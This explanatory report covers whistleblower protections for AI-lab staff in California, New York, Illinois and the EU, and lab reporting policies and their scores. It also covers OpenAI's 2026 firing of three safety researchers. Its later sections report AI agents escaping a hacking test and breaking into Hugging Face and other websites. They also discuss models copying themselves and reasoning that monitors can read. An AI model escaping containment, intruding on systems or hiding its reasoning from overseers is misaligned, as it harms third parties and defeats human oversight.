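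Critics think California's definition of a covered employee leaves out too many people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless called the law a step forward because it gives employees a secure channel, protects internal reports and requires employers to post notices of employees' rights.

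The text of SB 53 supports a partial defence of its narrow definition, which restricts warnings about lawful dangers but leaves all other employees free to report breaches of the new safety duties. Giving the wider right to people who assess these risks for a living makes some sense, since they are the least likely to mistake a routine test failure for an emergency. The California Legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which helps explain why it aimed the law at a few developers and very large harms.

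But the reasonable-cause test already filters out poorly founded warnings, so limiting protection by job title mostly excludes people whose warnings would be well founded. An engineer who maintains the servers may be the first to notice that a model has copied itself somewhere it shouldn't be. A lab can also change who is "responsible" for a risk by rewriting job descriptions, and a lab with a very small safety team would have very few covered employees. The law made broken safety promises reportable violations, so "illusion" is too strong a word for it overall, but the word is close to accurate for contractors and former staff who want to warn about a danger that breaks no law.

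### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 on frameworks and incident reports but omits its employee provisions. An early version had some, as Whistleblower Network News reported in *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), they covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's Attorney General. Cooley says they were removed by the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says they were removed in an earlier revision of the bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has no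 section on employees and gives nobody a private right to sue over a violation.

New York insiders lost less by this than they might have, because the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. Vote Smart's *Establishes Protections for Employees and Former Employees that Report Dangerous Business Activities* summarises a bill that Hochul signed to extend that law. Section 740 of the Labor Law now lets employees, former employees and individual contractors report a breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law is broken. They must reasonably believe what they report, but the danger need not meet a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. They can seek reinstatement, back pay and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

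If the three people with the power-grid warning had worked in Manhattan, New York law would therefore protect the product engineer as well as the safety researcher, and the contractor would have a much better case. They would normally have to try telling a supervisor before going to a public body. They could skip that step if the danger were imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believed that the supervisor already knew and would not act.

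From January, New York's RAISE Act will make it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework or fail to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. An employee who knows of either can report a violation without having to argue about how dangerous the conduct is. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, members of the public can report incidents to the state, and officials may choose whether to review these reports.

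SB 315 has a similar effect in Illinois. Staff there could already report dangers as well as breaches of law under the state's general whistleblower statute, and each duty that SB 315 places on a lab adds another violation they can report. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) treats the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York as together forming a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting.

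Each state's law mainly protects people who work in that state. Most of the labs' frontier work happens in California, which has the narrowest protection of the three for reporting dangers that break no law. A researcher in San Francisco normally cannot rely on New York's broader law, even if her employer also has an office there.

### New York asks for tips

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers to report "dangerous" or possibly unlawful conduct by companies developing AI, according to *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026). Workers can use her office's secure portal and, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), can do so anonymously.

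James's appeal covered both unsafe and illegal conduct, but she can sue only over illegal conduct. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists the laws she intends to use: a state law requiring companies to keep reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. She will also be able to use the RAISE Act from January. If an engineer had warned her that a lab was about to test a hacking model in a poorly contained environment, she might have had no law to enforce. Once the model had broken into another company's systems, she could have considered a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that intruded on other people's websites.

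An early tip could still be worth sending because it would show investigators what the lab had known and when, which would matter a great deal after an incident. James is also adding people to read such tips. On 17 November she announced an AI unit that will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, though it was still hiring lawyers at the end of the month.

A worker in California may have less protection if she reports through New York's portal. Section 1102.5 would probably protect her if she reported a suspected violation there, since it covers reports to government agencies and breaches of state and federal law. But if she is a covered employee warning of a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects her if she writes to California's Attorney General, not New York's.

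### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. Providers of the most capable models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. People with a professional connection to a provider can report suspected breaches through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

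Whistleblowers can submit reports through the EU's AI Act tool in any official EU language and any relevant format. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the system is encrypted and lets whistleblowers receive updates and answer further questions while staying anonymous. This helps because a regulator often cannot act on a first message. If an anonymous engineer reports that a lab skipped its test for biological risks, officials need to be able to ask which model was involved and when it happened.

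The office should report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Until 2 August 2026, whistleblowers' main safeguard was confidentiality. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which requires member states to forbid retaliation, did not automatically cover breaches of the AI Act before then, although some reports about product safety, privacy or information security qualified on other grounds. The directive now covers breaches of the Act.

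On the same day, the AI Office gained formal powers to investigate and penalise providers of general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company. These discussions may solve a problem faster than a formal investigation, but they may also alert the lab that somebody has talked. If only four people knew about the skipped test, the lab could work out whom to suspect from the questions alone.

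### When Europeans may go to the press

The directive protects more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, the self-employed, contractors' staff, unpaid trainees, job applicants and people who have left. If the contractor with the power-grid warning had worked for a lab in Dublin, she could still be protected despite leaving last month. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and revealed a breach. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it does not plainly violate them. The directive would not cover a danger that the AI Act does not address.

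She may report inside the company first, which member states are supposed to encourage, or go straight to a public authority. Reports to EU bodies such as the AI Office count the same way. She may go public if she has reported to an authority, whether or not she reported internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. She may also go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, that an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation.

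This is close to the last resort that the Right to Warn signatories wanted, and it adds the deadline that their letter lacked. It also partly answers Joshua Achiam's objection that safety staff might publish dangerous material whenever they thought it right. A whistleblower who breaks a confidentiality agreement avoids liability only if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She could tell a newspaper that the lab had skipped the biological test, but would find it very hard to justify publishing the test questions and the model's answers.

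If she then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. The directive also forbids employers to use a contract, including an arbitration clause signed in advance, to take these rights away. But it operates through national laws, so deadlines, compensation and the quality of the courts vary by country.

### Staff employed outside the EU

Much of the information the AI Office wants is in California. A researcher in San Francisco who has a professional connection to a provider appears to be entitled to use the reporting tool, but the directive's protections against retaliation probably will not cover her. The national laws that implement the directive mainly govern employment in Europe, and a Californian judge hearing a dispute between a Californian lab and its employee would have little reason to apply Irish labour law.

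American law protects someone from a California lab less if she reports to the EU's AI Office than if she reports to American authorities. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers breaches of federal, state and local law, but not of the EU's AI Act. The federal immunity for trade secrets does not cover disclosures to EU officials. If she sends the AI Office a confidential test design, the lab could sue her even though the office invited the report.

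Facts that suggest a breach of the EU's AI Act will often suggest a breach of Californian law too, because a lab that skipped a test for the Act may well have promised that test in its framework. A whistleblower in California could then report it to the state's Attorney General, who may pass the report on to the federal government or state agencies, though SB 53 does not mention foreign regulators. If she writes to Brussels, her main protection is anonymity. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU and depend on British whistleblower law.

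### If federal law overrides the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, Cooley reported. President Trump had already signed an executive order that suggested several ways to challenge those laws, including arguing that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws remain in force unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

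The usual case for a single federal rule is that a lab releases the same model in every state and gains nothing from preparing slightly different reports for California and New York. Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* reports that the attorneys general of 23 states, including California, New York and Illinois, asked for comprehensive federal regulation in September. They said they were meanwhile trying to hold labs accountable under existing state laws, so their request does not necessarily mean they want to lose those laws.

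How much protection insiders would lose depends on the wording of the federal law. For three years, the House draft of June 2026 would have overridden rules such as SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. If that duty disappeared and nothing replaced it, a lab that skipped a promised test might again be breaking no law. Section 1102.5 would remain in force, because it applies to every employer in California, but the product engineer who reported the skipped test would have no violation to point to, as in 2025.

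The safety researcher's position is less clear. A lab could argue that SB 53's whistleblower chapter applies only to frontier developers, so it must be invalidated with the rest of the law. She would answer that the chapter regulates how companies treat their staff rather than how they develop models. A court might agree with her, but she would have to decide before the ruling whether to speak.

If Congress replaced the state duties with federal ones, most Californian employees would lose little, since section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations. Covered employees could still lose the right to warn of dangers that break no law, along with the anonymous channel and the ban on restrictive contracts. New York's section 740 applies to employers in general and would probably survive either version, so staff there could keep reporting serious dangers whatever happened to the RAISE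 Act.

In late November, Representative Trahan was working on an approach that would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. This would be safer for insiders, but courts could still have to compare laws that are strict in different ways. For example, a federal law might require more safety tests than California does but give employees no anonymous channel. Congress could avoid such disputes by stating that the federal law leaves state whistleblower protections in place, and by making a lab's failure to follow its own safety framework a federal violation.

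## Reporting channels run by the labs, and independent help for insiders

Most insiders tell their employer first, even where the law lets them go straight to a regulator. In 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021, the whistleblower had told their employer first, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that helps lab employees raise concerns. AIWI expects the share at AI labs to be at least as high.

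AIWI also reports that in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented, the victim had first reported internally. This percentage and the previous one describe different groups, so comparing them doesn't show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. An employer can also hardly punish a report it doesn't know about. Employees still have good reason to read their company's reporting rules before relying on them.

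### What the companies have published

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies compared here with a public, general whistleblowing policy. Its Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, covers everything from theft to unsafe models. Anthropic has published a policy only for reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which contains its main safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no public equivalent in June 2026. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, relied on codes of conduct and the companies' answers to a survey.

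In the table, "by its marks" means that the entry is inferred from the institute's scores, because the rules themselves are not public.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Staff, contractors and others providing services; former staff only where EU law requires | Staff and directors; apparently research partners and evaluators too | Staff and extended workforce; former staff too, by its marks | Staff; former staff and contractors too, by its marks | Employees |
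| What they may report | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Breaches of the RSP; unpublished policies cover the rest | Breaches of Google's code of conduct; AI safety too, by its marks | Harassment and breaches of its code; a protocol for AI dangers was in development | Imminent threats to public safety, to government agencies; other details not public |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages, by its marks | No evidence of two-way messages | Yes for AI reports under the planned protocol | No evidence |
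| Who looks into reports | Compliance, with other teams or technical experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Not public | For AI reports, a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not public |
| Whether the board sees reports | Some, at the company's discretion | No evidence of a separate line for complaints about executives | A separate line for complaints about executives, by its marks | No evidence of such a line | No evidence of such a line |
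| Retaliation | Ban, with a later check in some cases | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban, according to its survey answers |
| Usage figures | None | None regularly; some informally, in a review with METR | None | None | None |
| Main source | OpenAI | AIWI | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute |

California law now requires large developers to give some employees an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with directors. The requirement applies whether or not a developer's policy mentions it, but employees are more likely to have read the policy than the statute.

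Outside the EU, OpenAI's definition of "personnel" does not mention former staff, which leaves a gap. Someone who realises a month after leaving that she should have reported a problem has no clear promise that OpenAI will not retaliate. Such a promise would matter to her if she still holds equity.

Anthropic's policy has a different weakness, which is that its anonymous channel covers only possible breaches of its RSP commitments. The narrower those commitments become, the less employees can report through it. Anthropic lists two other internal channels for safety concerns, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggestions, but doesn't describe either as anonymous. The institute criticises Anthropic for weakening its pledge to pause development in the 2026 revision of the RSP. An employee who thinks Anthropic should pause may therefore be objecting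 to a decision that the RSP now allows.

It also matters who receives the reports. At Anthropic in December 2025, they went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the officer then in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He would know what the policy required, but some reports would reflect badly on his own work even if they did not name him. Meta's plan to send AI reports to its Chief AI Officer raises the same concern, because he leads the development of its models.

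xAI gave the shortest reason for keeping its policy private. The Future of Life Institute (2025) printed it: "Only applies to xAI employees". That explains why outsiders cannot use the policy, but not why they should be unable to judge it. A company could more reasonably object that its lawyers need time to prepare an internal document for release, and that publication does little for staff who can already read it. But recruits cannot read it before they join, and neither can the public, who depend on the staff to speak up.

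### One report at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy is detailed enough to show how a report would be handled. For example, a researcher there might discover on Monday that a model due for release on Friday has not had a test required by the Preparedness Framework, and her team leader might tell her not to worry.

OpenAI would prefer employees with safety concerns to keep discussing them with colleagues, because safety questions take a lot of context to judge. But employees may go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the anonymous Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify people who use the line, and that it can send them questions without learning their names.

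The next step depends on how Compliance classifies the report. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an "AI Safety Concern", but treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The researcher knows only that the test result is missing. It would take an investigation to find out whether somebody skipped the test deliberately, but Compliance might not open one unless it already suspects this.

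If Compliance treats the report as one of misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. It normally promises an update within 30 days. In some kinds of case, including those about retaliation, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closure to ask whether she has suffered retaliation.

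The procedure for safety concerns has neither these time limits nor the conflict check. Compliance reviews the matter with "relevant subject matter experts", and OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. OpenAI will tell the researcher when the review is over but doesn't say how long that may take, so the model could be on sale before she hears anything.

Compliance also asks a narrower question than hers, which is whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If a vice president knew the test was missing and approved the release anyway, Compliance may call this a business decision and close the case. OpenAI has a sensible reason for this approach, since compliance officers are not qualified to overrule researchers on whether a model is safe. But a compliance officer can determine whether a required test took place, because that is a question of fact.

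A conflict of interest could stop the report at several points:

- Classification. Compliance could treat a deliberate breach as a disagreement between colleagues. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the team's independence from lawyers, HR and executives ambiguous.
- Expert review. The people who understand the test best may be the ones who skipped it, and OpenAI does not promise to exclude them.
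- Escalation. Compliance may refer the matter to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate". If senior leaders approved the release, the researcher would want the committee to hear about it, but the policy gives her no direct route there. The Future of Life Institute adds that OpenAI's leaders can override the advisory group.
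- Closure. The policy gives her no right of appeal. In a misconduct case, the investigator agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager", and OpenAI does not specify how it chooses that manager.

OpenAI also tells staff that they may report to a government authority at any time without telling the company, and it links them to the California Attorney General's hotline. This is a clear improvement on the terms that whistleblowers described to the SEC in 2024, which required staff to get the company's permission first.

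However, the policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, which Compliance and the security teams may investigate. So a researcher who uses the Integrity Line is confiding in a team that may also look for leakers. Most large companies probably have a similar arrangement, but this overlap makes the promise of anonymity more important.

AIWI found several duties under California law missing from OpenAI's policy, including monthly updates and a separate process for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may carry out these duties anyway. AIWI also doubts that staff could enforce the promise not to retaliate, except where a statute already protects them. But OpenAI lets all its staff use the anonymous channel, which is more than California requires, so a product engineer who happens to see alarming test results can at least report them anonymously.

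### What the assessors measured

Two groups have tried to score such policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have received 54%.

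Stelling and colleagues assess risk culture, which includes whether staff can speak up, as part of risk governance. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that matched its best peer on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, the widest such gap in the study. They suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented. The governance score also covers audits, board oversight and how decisions are allocated, so it is only a rough guide to how easily an engineer can object to a launch. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might discover a skipped test without a whistleblower.

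The Future of Life Institute looks at whistleblowing more directly, marking each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items drawn mainly from the EU's Whistleblower Directive and international guidelines such as ISO 37002. The items fall into five categories, and a company's overall mark is the average of its category marks. An item on which the institute has no information scores zero.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
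|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The marks have risen quickly, but much of the rise may be due to companies telling the institute more rather than treating staff differently. Google does not appear to have answered the survey when the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave it 1.5. By that winter, both Google and Anthropic had answered, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave them much higher marks. Meta's mark more than doubled in 2026, when it also answered. It is fair to reward openness, but a low mark can therefore mean either that a company's policy is bad or that the company has not disclosed it.

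The order of the top three companies in 2026 means very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy explicitly provides for it. A ten for that item would raise OpenAI's overall mark to 5.6, level with Google's. But the institute also gave OpenAI ten for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy. Unless that ten was based on a survey answer, correcting both marks would leave OpenAI's overall mark unchanged. Google's four marks for AI-specific provisions are all ten, but its mark for the category is nine. If that were also ten, Google would come first.

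The institute gave none of the companies any points for measuring how well its reporting system works, having an outsider certify it, or watching for retaliation for a year after a case closes. Only Meta scored at all in the category for running and checking the system, because it trains its staff.

### Good marks and bad contracts

An assessor can't tell from a policy alone whether the company follows it or what else its staff have signed. In 2026 the institute gave Google nine out of ten for making clear that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety, and full marks for protecting responsible disclosures to the media. Less than five months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, Andreas Kirsch published his lifetime ban on criticising Google, which by his account had no exception for protected disclosures.

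Google's survey answers may still have been accurate, because a company can adopt a generous policy and leave an older, harsher clause in its contracts. But an employee deciding whether to speak will look at the contract she signed, and she may never learn what Google told a non-profit about its policy.

The institute's reviewers called Meta's marks for policy reasonable, but said that Meta had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Similarly, OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, while it was still using the exit papers that caused the scandal of 2024. Outsiders would have learned nothing about those papers from high marks for the hotline.

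To judge practice, the institute looks separately at each company's record of known retaliation, restrictive contracts, leaks, and departures over safety. Its standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That would be much better evidence than a policy, but a company-wide figure can mislead. In a company of 1,000 people, 760 might agree while all 50 members of the safety team disagree. A company should publish the safety team's answers separately if the team is large enough to protect individuals' anonymity.

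Published figures on how staff use the channel would also help. The institute says that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so large companies can evidently do it. AIWI wants AI labs to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation, and whether reporters were satisfied. If 36 of 40 reporters withheld their names, staff would seem to trust the hotline more than they trust their managers. A lab that received only three reports might have to combine several years of figures to avoid revealing who made them.

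Anthropic promised "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews" of compliance with its reporting policy, and AIWI knew of no other frontier lab that had promised this. But Anthropic had not explained what it would measure, and in 2026 the institute still gave it zero for measuring effectiveness.

### The campaign for published policies

AIWI began in 2024 under Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, two former technology entrepreneurs. Its host, the long-established German charity Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), announced the "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025. The campaigners ask labs to publish their whistleblowing policies and then show that the policies work. More than 35 signatories joined, including former lab employees and legal experts.

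Since then, Anthropic has published its partial policy, and OpenAI has replaced its three-page October 2024 policy with a 13-page one. AIWI had assessed the older version and discussed its findings with OpenAI's leaders. AIWI judged that the new policy fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. However, OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving the assessment.

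California's law is probably part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic published their policies. It took effect less than two weeks before OpenAI published its new policy, which names the law. AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first lab to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, but Anthropic published two weeks before the law took effect. Competition may also matter. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, thought the two companies' moves could pressure other labs to follow.

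AIWI is an advocate as well as an assessor. Koch and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that a lab left to police itself shares only what it wants. Such advocacy does not make AIWI's reading of OpenAI's policy unfair, and AIWI praised the policy as the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. Its claims about staff opinion need more caution. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy, but a group that helps whistleblowers is likely to hear more from worried employees than from contented ones, so this evidence does not establish that the same is true of most employees.

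### Advice from outside the company

AIWI recommends that insiders consult an independent lawyer before they escalate anything serious, even inside the company. A lawyer can check which law protects the report, what the employee's contracts forbid, and whether the company could take back her equity. An employee can easily get this wrong alone. For instance, the Supreme Court has held that the ban on retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, does not protect an employee who reports only to her employer and not to the SEC. Other laws, including California's, do protect internal reports.

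The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, goes further and generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by the company's lawyers. Those lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass a complaint on to the government. The center's leader, Stephen Kohn, makes his living representing whistleblowers, but he is right about the lawyers' duty. His advice suits someone reporting a completed fraud better than someone worried about a release on Friday, because only the company can quickly postpone the release. The OpenAI researcher could report both internally and externally on the same day.

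Legal help costs money, and a junior employee may not know whom to ask. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with specialised non-profits and pro bono lawyers. AIWI also offers Defense Grants to help pay for support.

Some insiders first need to know whether their worry makes technical sense. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them put anonymous questions to independent experts over a secure platform without revealing confidential information. They help choose the experts.

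For example, an engineer might know that her lab checks only 1% of what its AI agents do. She could ask the expert how much of an agent's activity a company would need to check to notice the agent trying to copy itself to another computer. If he says "nearly all of it", she has good reason to pursue her concern. If he says 1% could be enough provided the company selects the riskiest actions, she can then find out whether her lab does that.

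The expert cannot tell her whether her lab's checks are adequate, because she has not described them. Giving him more detail would improve his answer but bring her closer to breaking her confidentiality agreement. The federal immunity for trade secrets would not cover what she told him. She should therefore show a detailed question to a lawyer before she sends it.

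## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, and access for outside evaluators

OpenAI dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dismissals followed a company investigation into what staff had been telling an outside safety expert. The Wall Street Journal broke the news the same day. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit evaluator that examined the company's most serious incident of the year.

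Less than three weeks before the dismissals, Sam Altman had promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI with access close to an employee's. After the dismissals, staff had reason to wonder how much they could safely tell the evaluators.

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and when

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face.

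The public learned of this incident, and of others, in stages:

- 16 July. Hugging Face announced the breach.
- 21 July. OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. By its own account, it had identified them as the likely attackers only the day before.
- 26 August. METR and OpenAI published reports. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.
- 4 September. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.
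- Late September. The New York Times reported incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites.

People who wanted tighter regulation disagreed about how OpenAI had behaved in July. A letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, called the incident a warning shot but said that OpenAI had "diligently reported" it. Koch and his co-authors stressed that OpenAI spoke only after Hugging Face had. If OpenAI's dates are right, it could hardly have spoken much sooner, and the better criticism is that it took so long to notice the incident. Members of Congress complained in a letter to Altman, published by Representative Casar's office, that the company had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the logs.

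The hijacking of the German website is harder for OpenAI to explain. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) noted that, according to the researchers who investigated the hijacking, OpenAI seemed to have known of it by June and had taken steps to cut off access. If so, OpenAI knew weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents were misusing other people's websites, and told nobody outside the company. Blumenthal asked when it had learned of such incidents and why it had not disclosed them. Koch and his co-authors quote Altman's explanation, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

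Members of Congress who asked for more information got little. In a follow-up letter, Casar wrote that OpenAI had not answered several of his August questions, including what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took. He pointed out that METR had listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question, and gave the company until 15 September to reply in full.

### Korbak's work with METR

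The evidence about the attack was in OpenAI's own records, so outsiders could check the company's account only if OpenAI gave them access. It gave access to METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits. Much of what is known about the arrangement comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

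People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR then hired Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist at the time, to help interpret the logs. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

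Balesni knew Greenblatt's work through a proposal about how AI models reason. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and researchers can read it to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. Some new designs would let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni said that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

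On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the source. Its security team summoned the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

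### The two accounts, point by point

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, and each also posted a personal statement on X. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. The Indian Express (2026) and Financial Express reproduce most of these statements. The table compares the statements with what both sides later told The Wall Street Journal.

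| Point | The researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pretext for punishing their safety concerns or their work with outsiders | They violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" | Disputed |
| What information, and when | OpenAI gave them nothing in writing | It has published no details | Undisclosed |
| Disappearing messages on Signal | Korbak calls them basic security practice | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason | Use agreed, importance disputed |
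| The leak about Astra | All three deny it, and so does Greenblatt | It suspected them, but has published no finding | Undisclosed |
| An executive's inbox | Wang opened an email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself | Access agreed, OpenAI's objection undisclosed |
| Earlier safety concerns | They had raised them for months | They had, and it valued this | Agreed, but any link to the dismissals disputed |
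| Effect on colleagues | Staff are afraid to speak to outsiders | Staff debate safety every day, often critically | Disputed |
| Future policy | Keep outside evaluators, and keep models' reasoning readable | It agrees with both aims | Agreed |

OpenAI changed how it described its accusation over time. At first, according to Common Dreams, the company told staff that the researchers had shared confidential information with "a third-party AI safety organization". Korbak said his managers told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The statement of 9 October referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". Later the company spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These descriptions could all be true of the same events, but they are broad enough to fit almost anything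 the researchers might have done.

Wang's case fits them least well. She said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, but the inbox stayed mixed in with her own on her phone. OpenAI then told the Journal that the access was not the problem. It may have objected to what she did with the email, which she says she did not share, or it may have had another reason.

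OpenAI has a respectable reason for saying little in public, because if the researchers did reveal a secret design, it could not prove this without describing the design. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private. But neither reason would prevent it from explaining its concerns to the three researchers. "If OpenAI has specific concerns, I invite them to write to us directly," Balesni posted, as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A private letter would not have exposed any secret they didn't already know, though OpenAI's lawyers may have advised against one in case it ended up in court.

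In their letter, the researchers described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and said that OpenAI was making its internal policies as it went along. If, as a result, nobody had written down which channels Korbak could use, he could have believed in good faith that his messages to METR's team were within the rules, since talking to METR was his job. A manager could just as sincerely have believed that an employee with access to the company's most sensitive records should not have discussed them in messages that nobody could check afterwards.

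### What has happened since

OpenAI has published no evidence for its accusations, and none of the three researchers is publicly known to have sued. The staff response is hard to judge from outside. Korbak said former colleagues were telling him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute and the colleagues are anonymous. After the first report, Representative Greg Casar accused OpenAI of "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send it a demand for transparency. No reply has become public.

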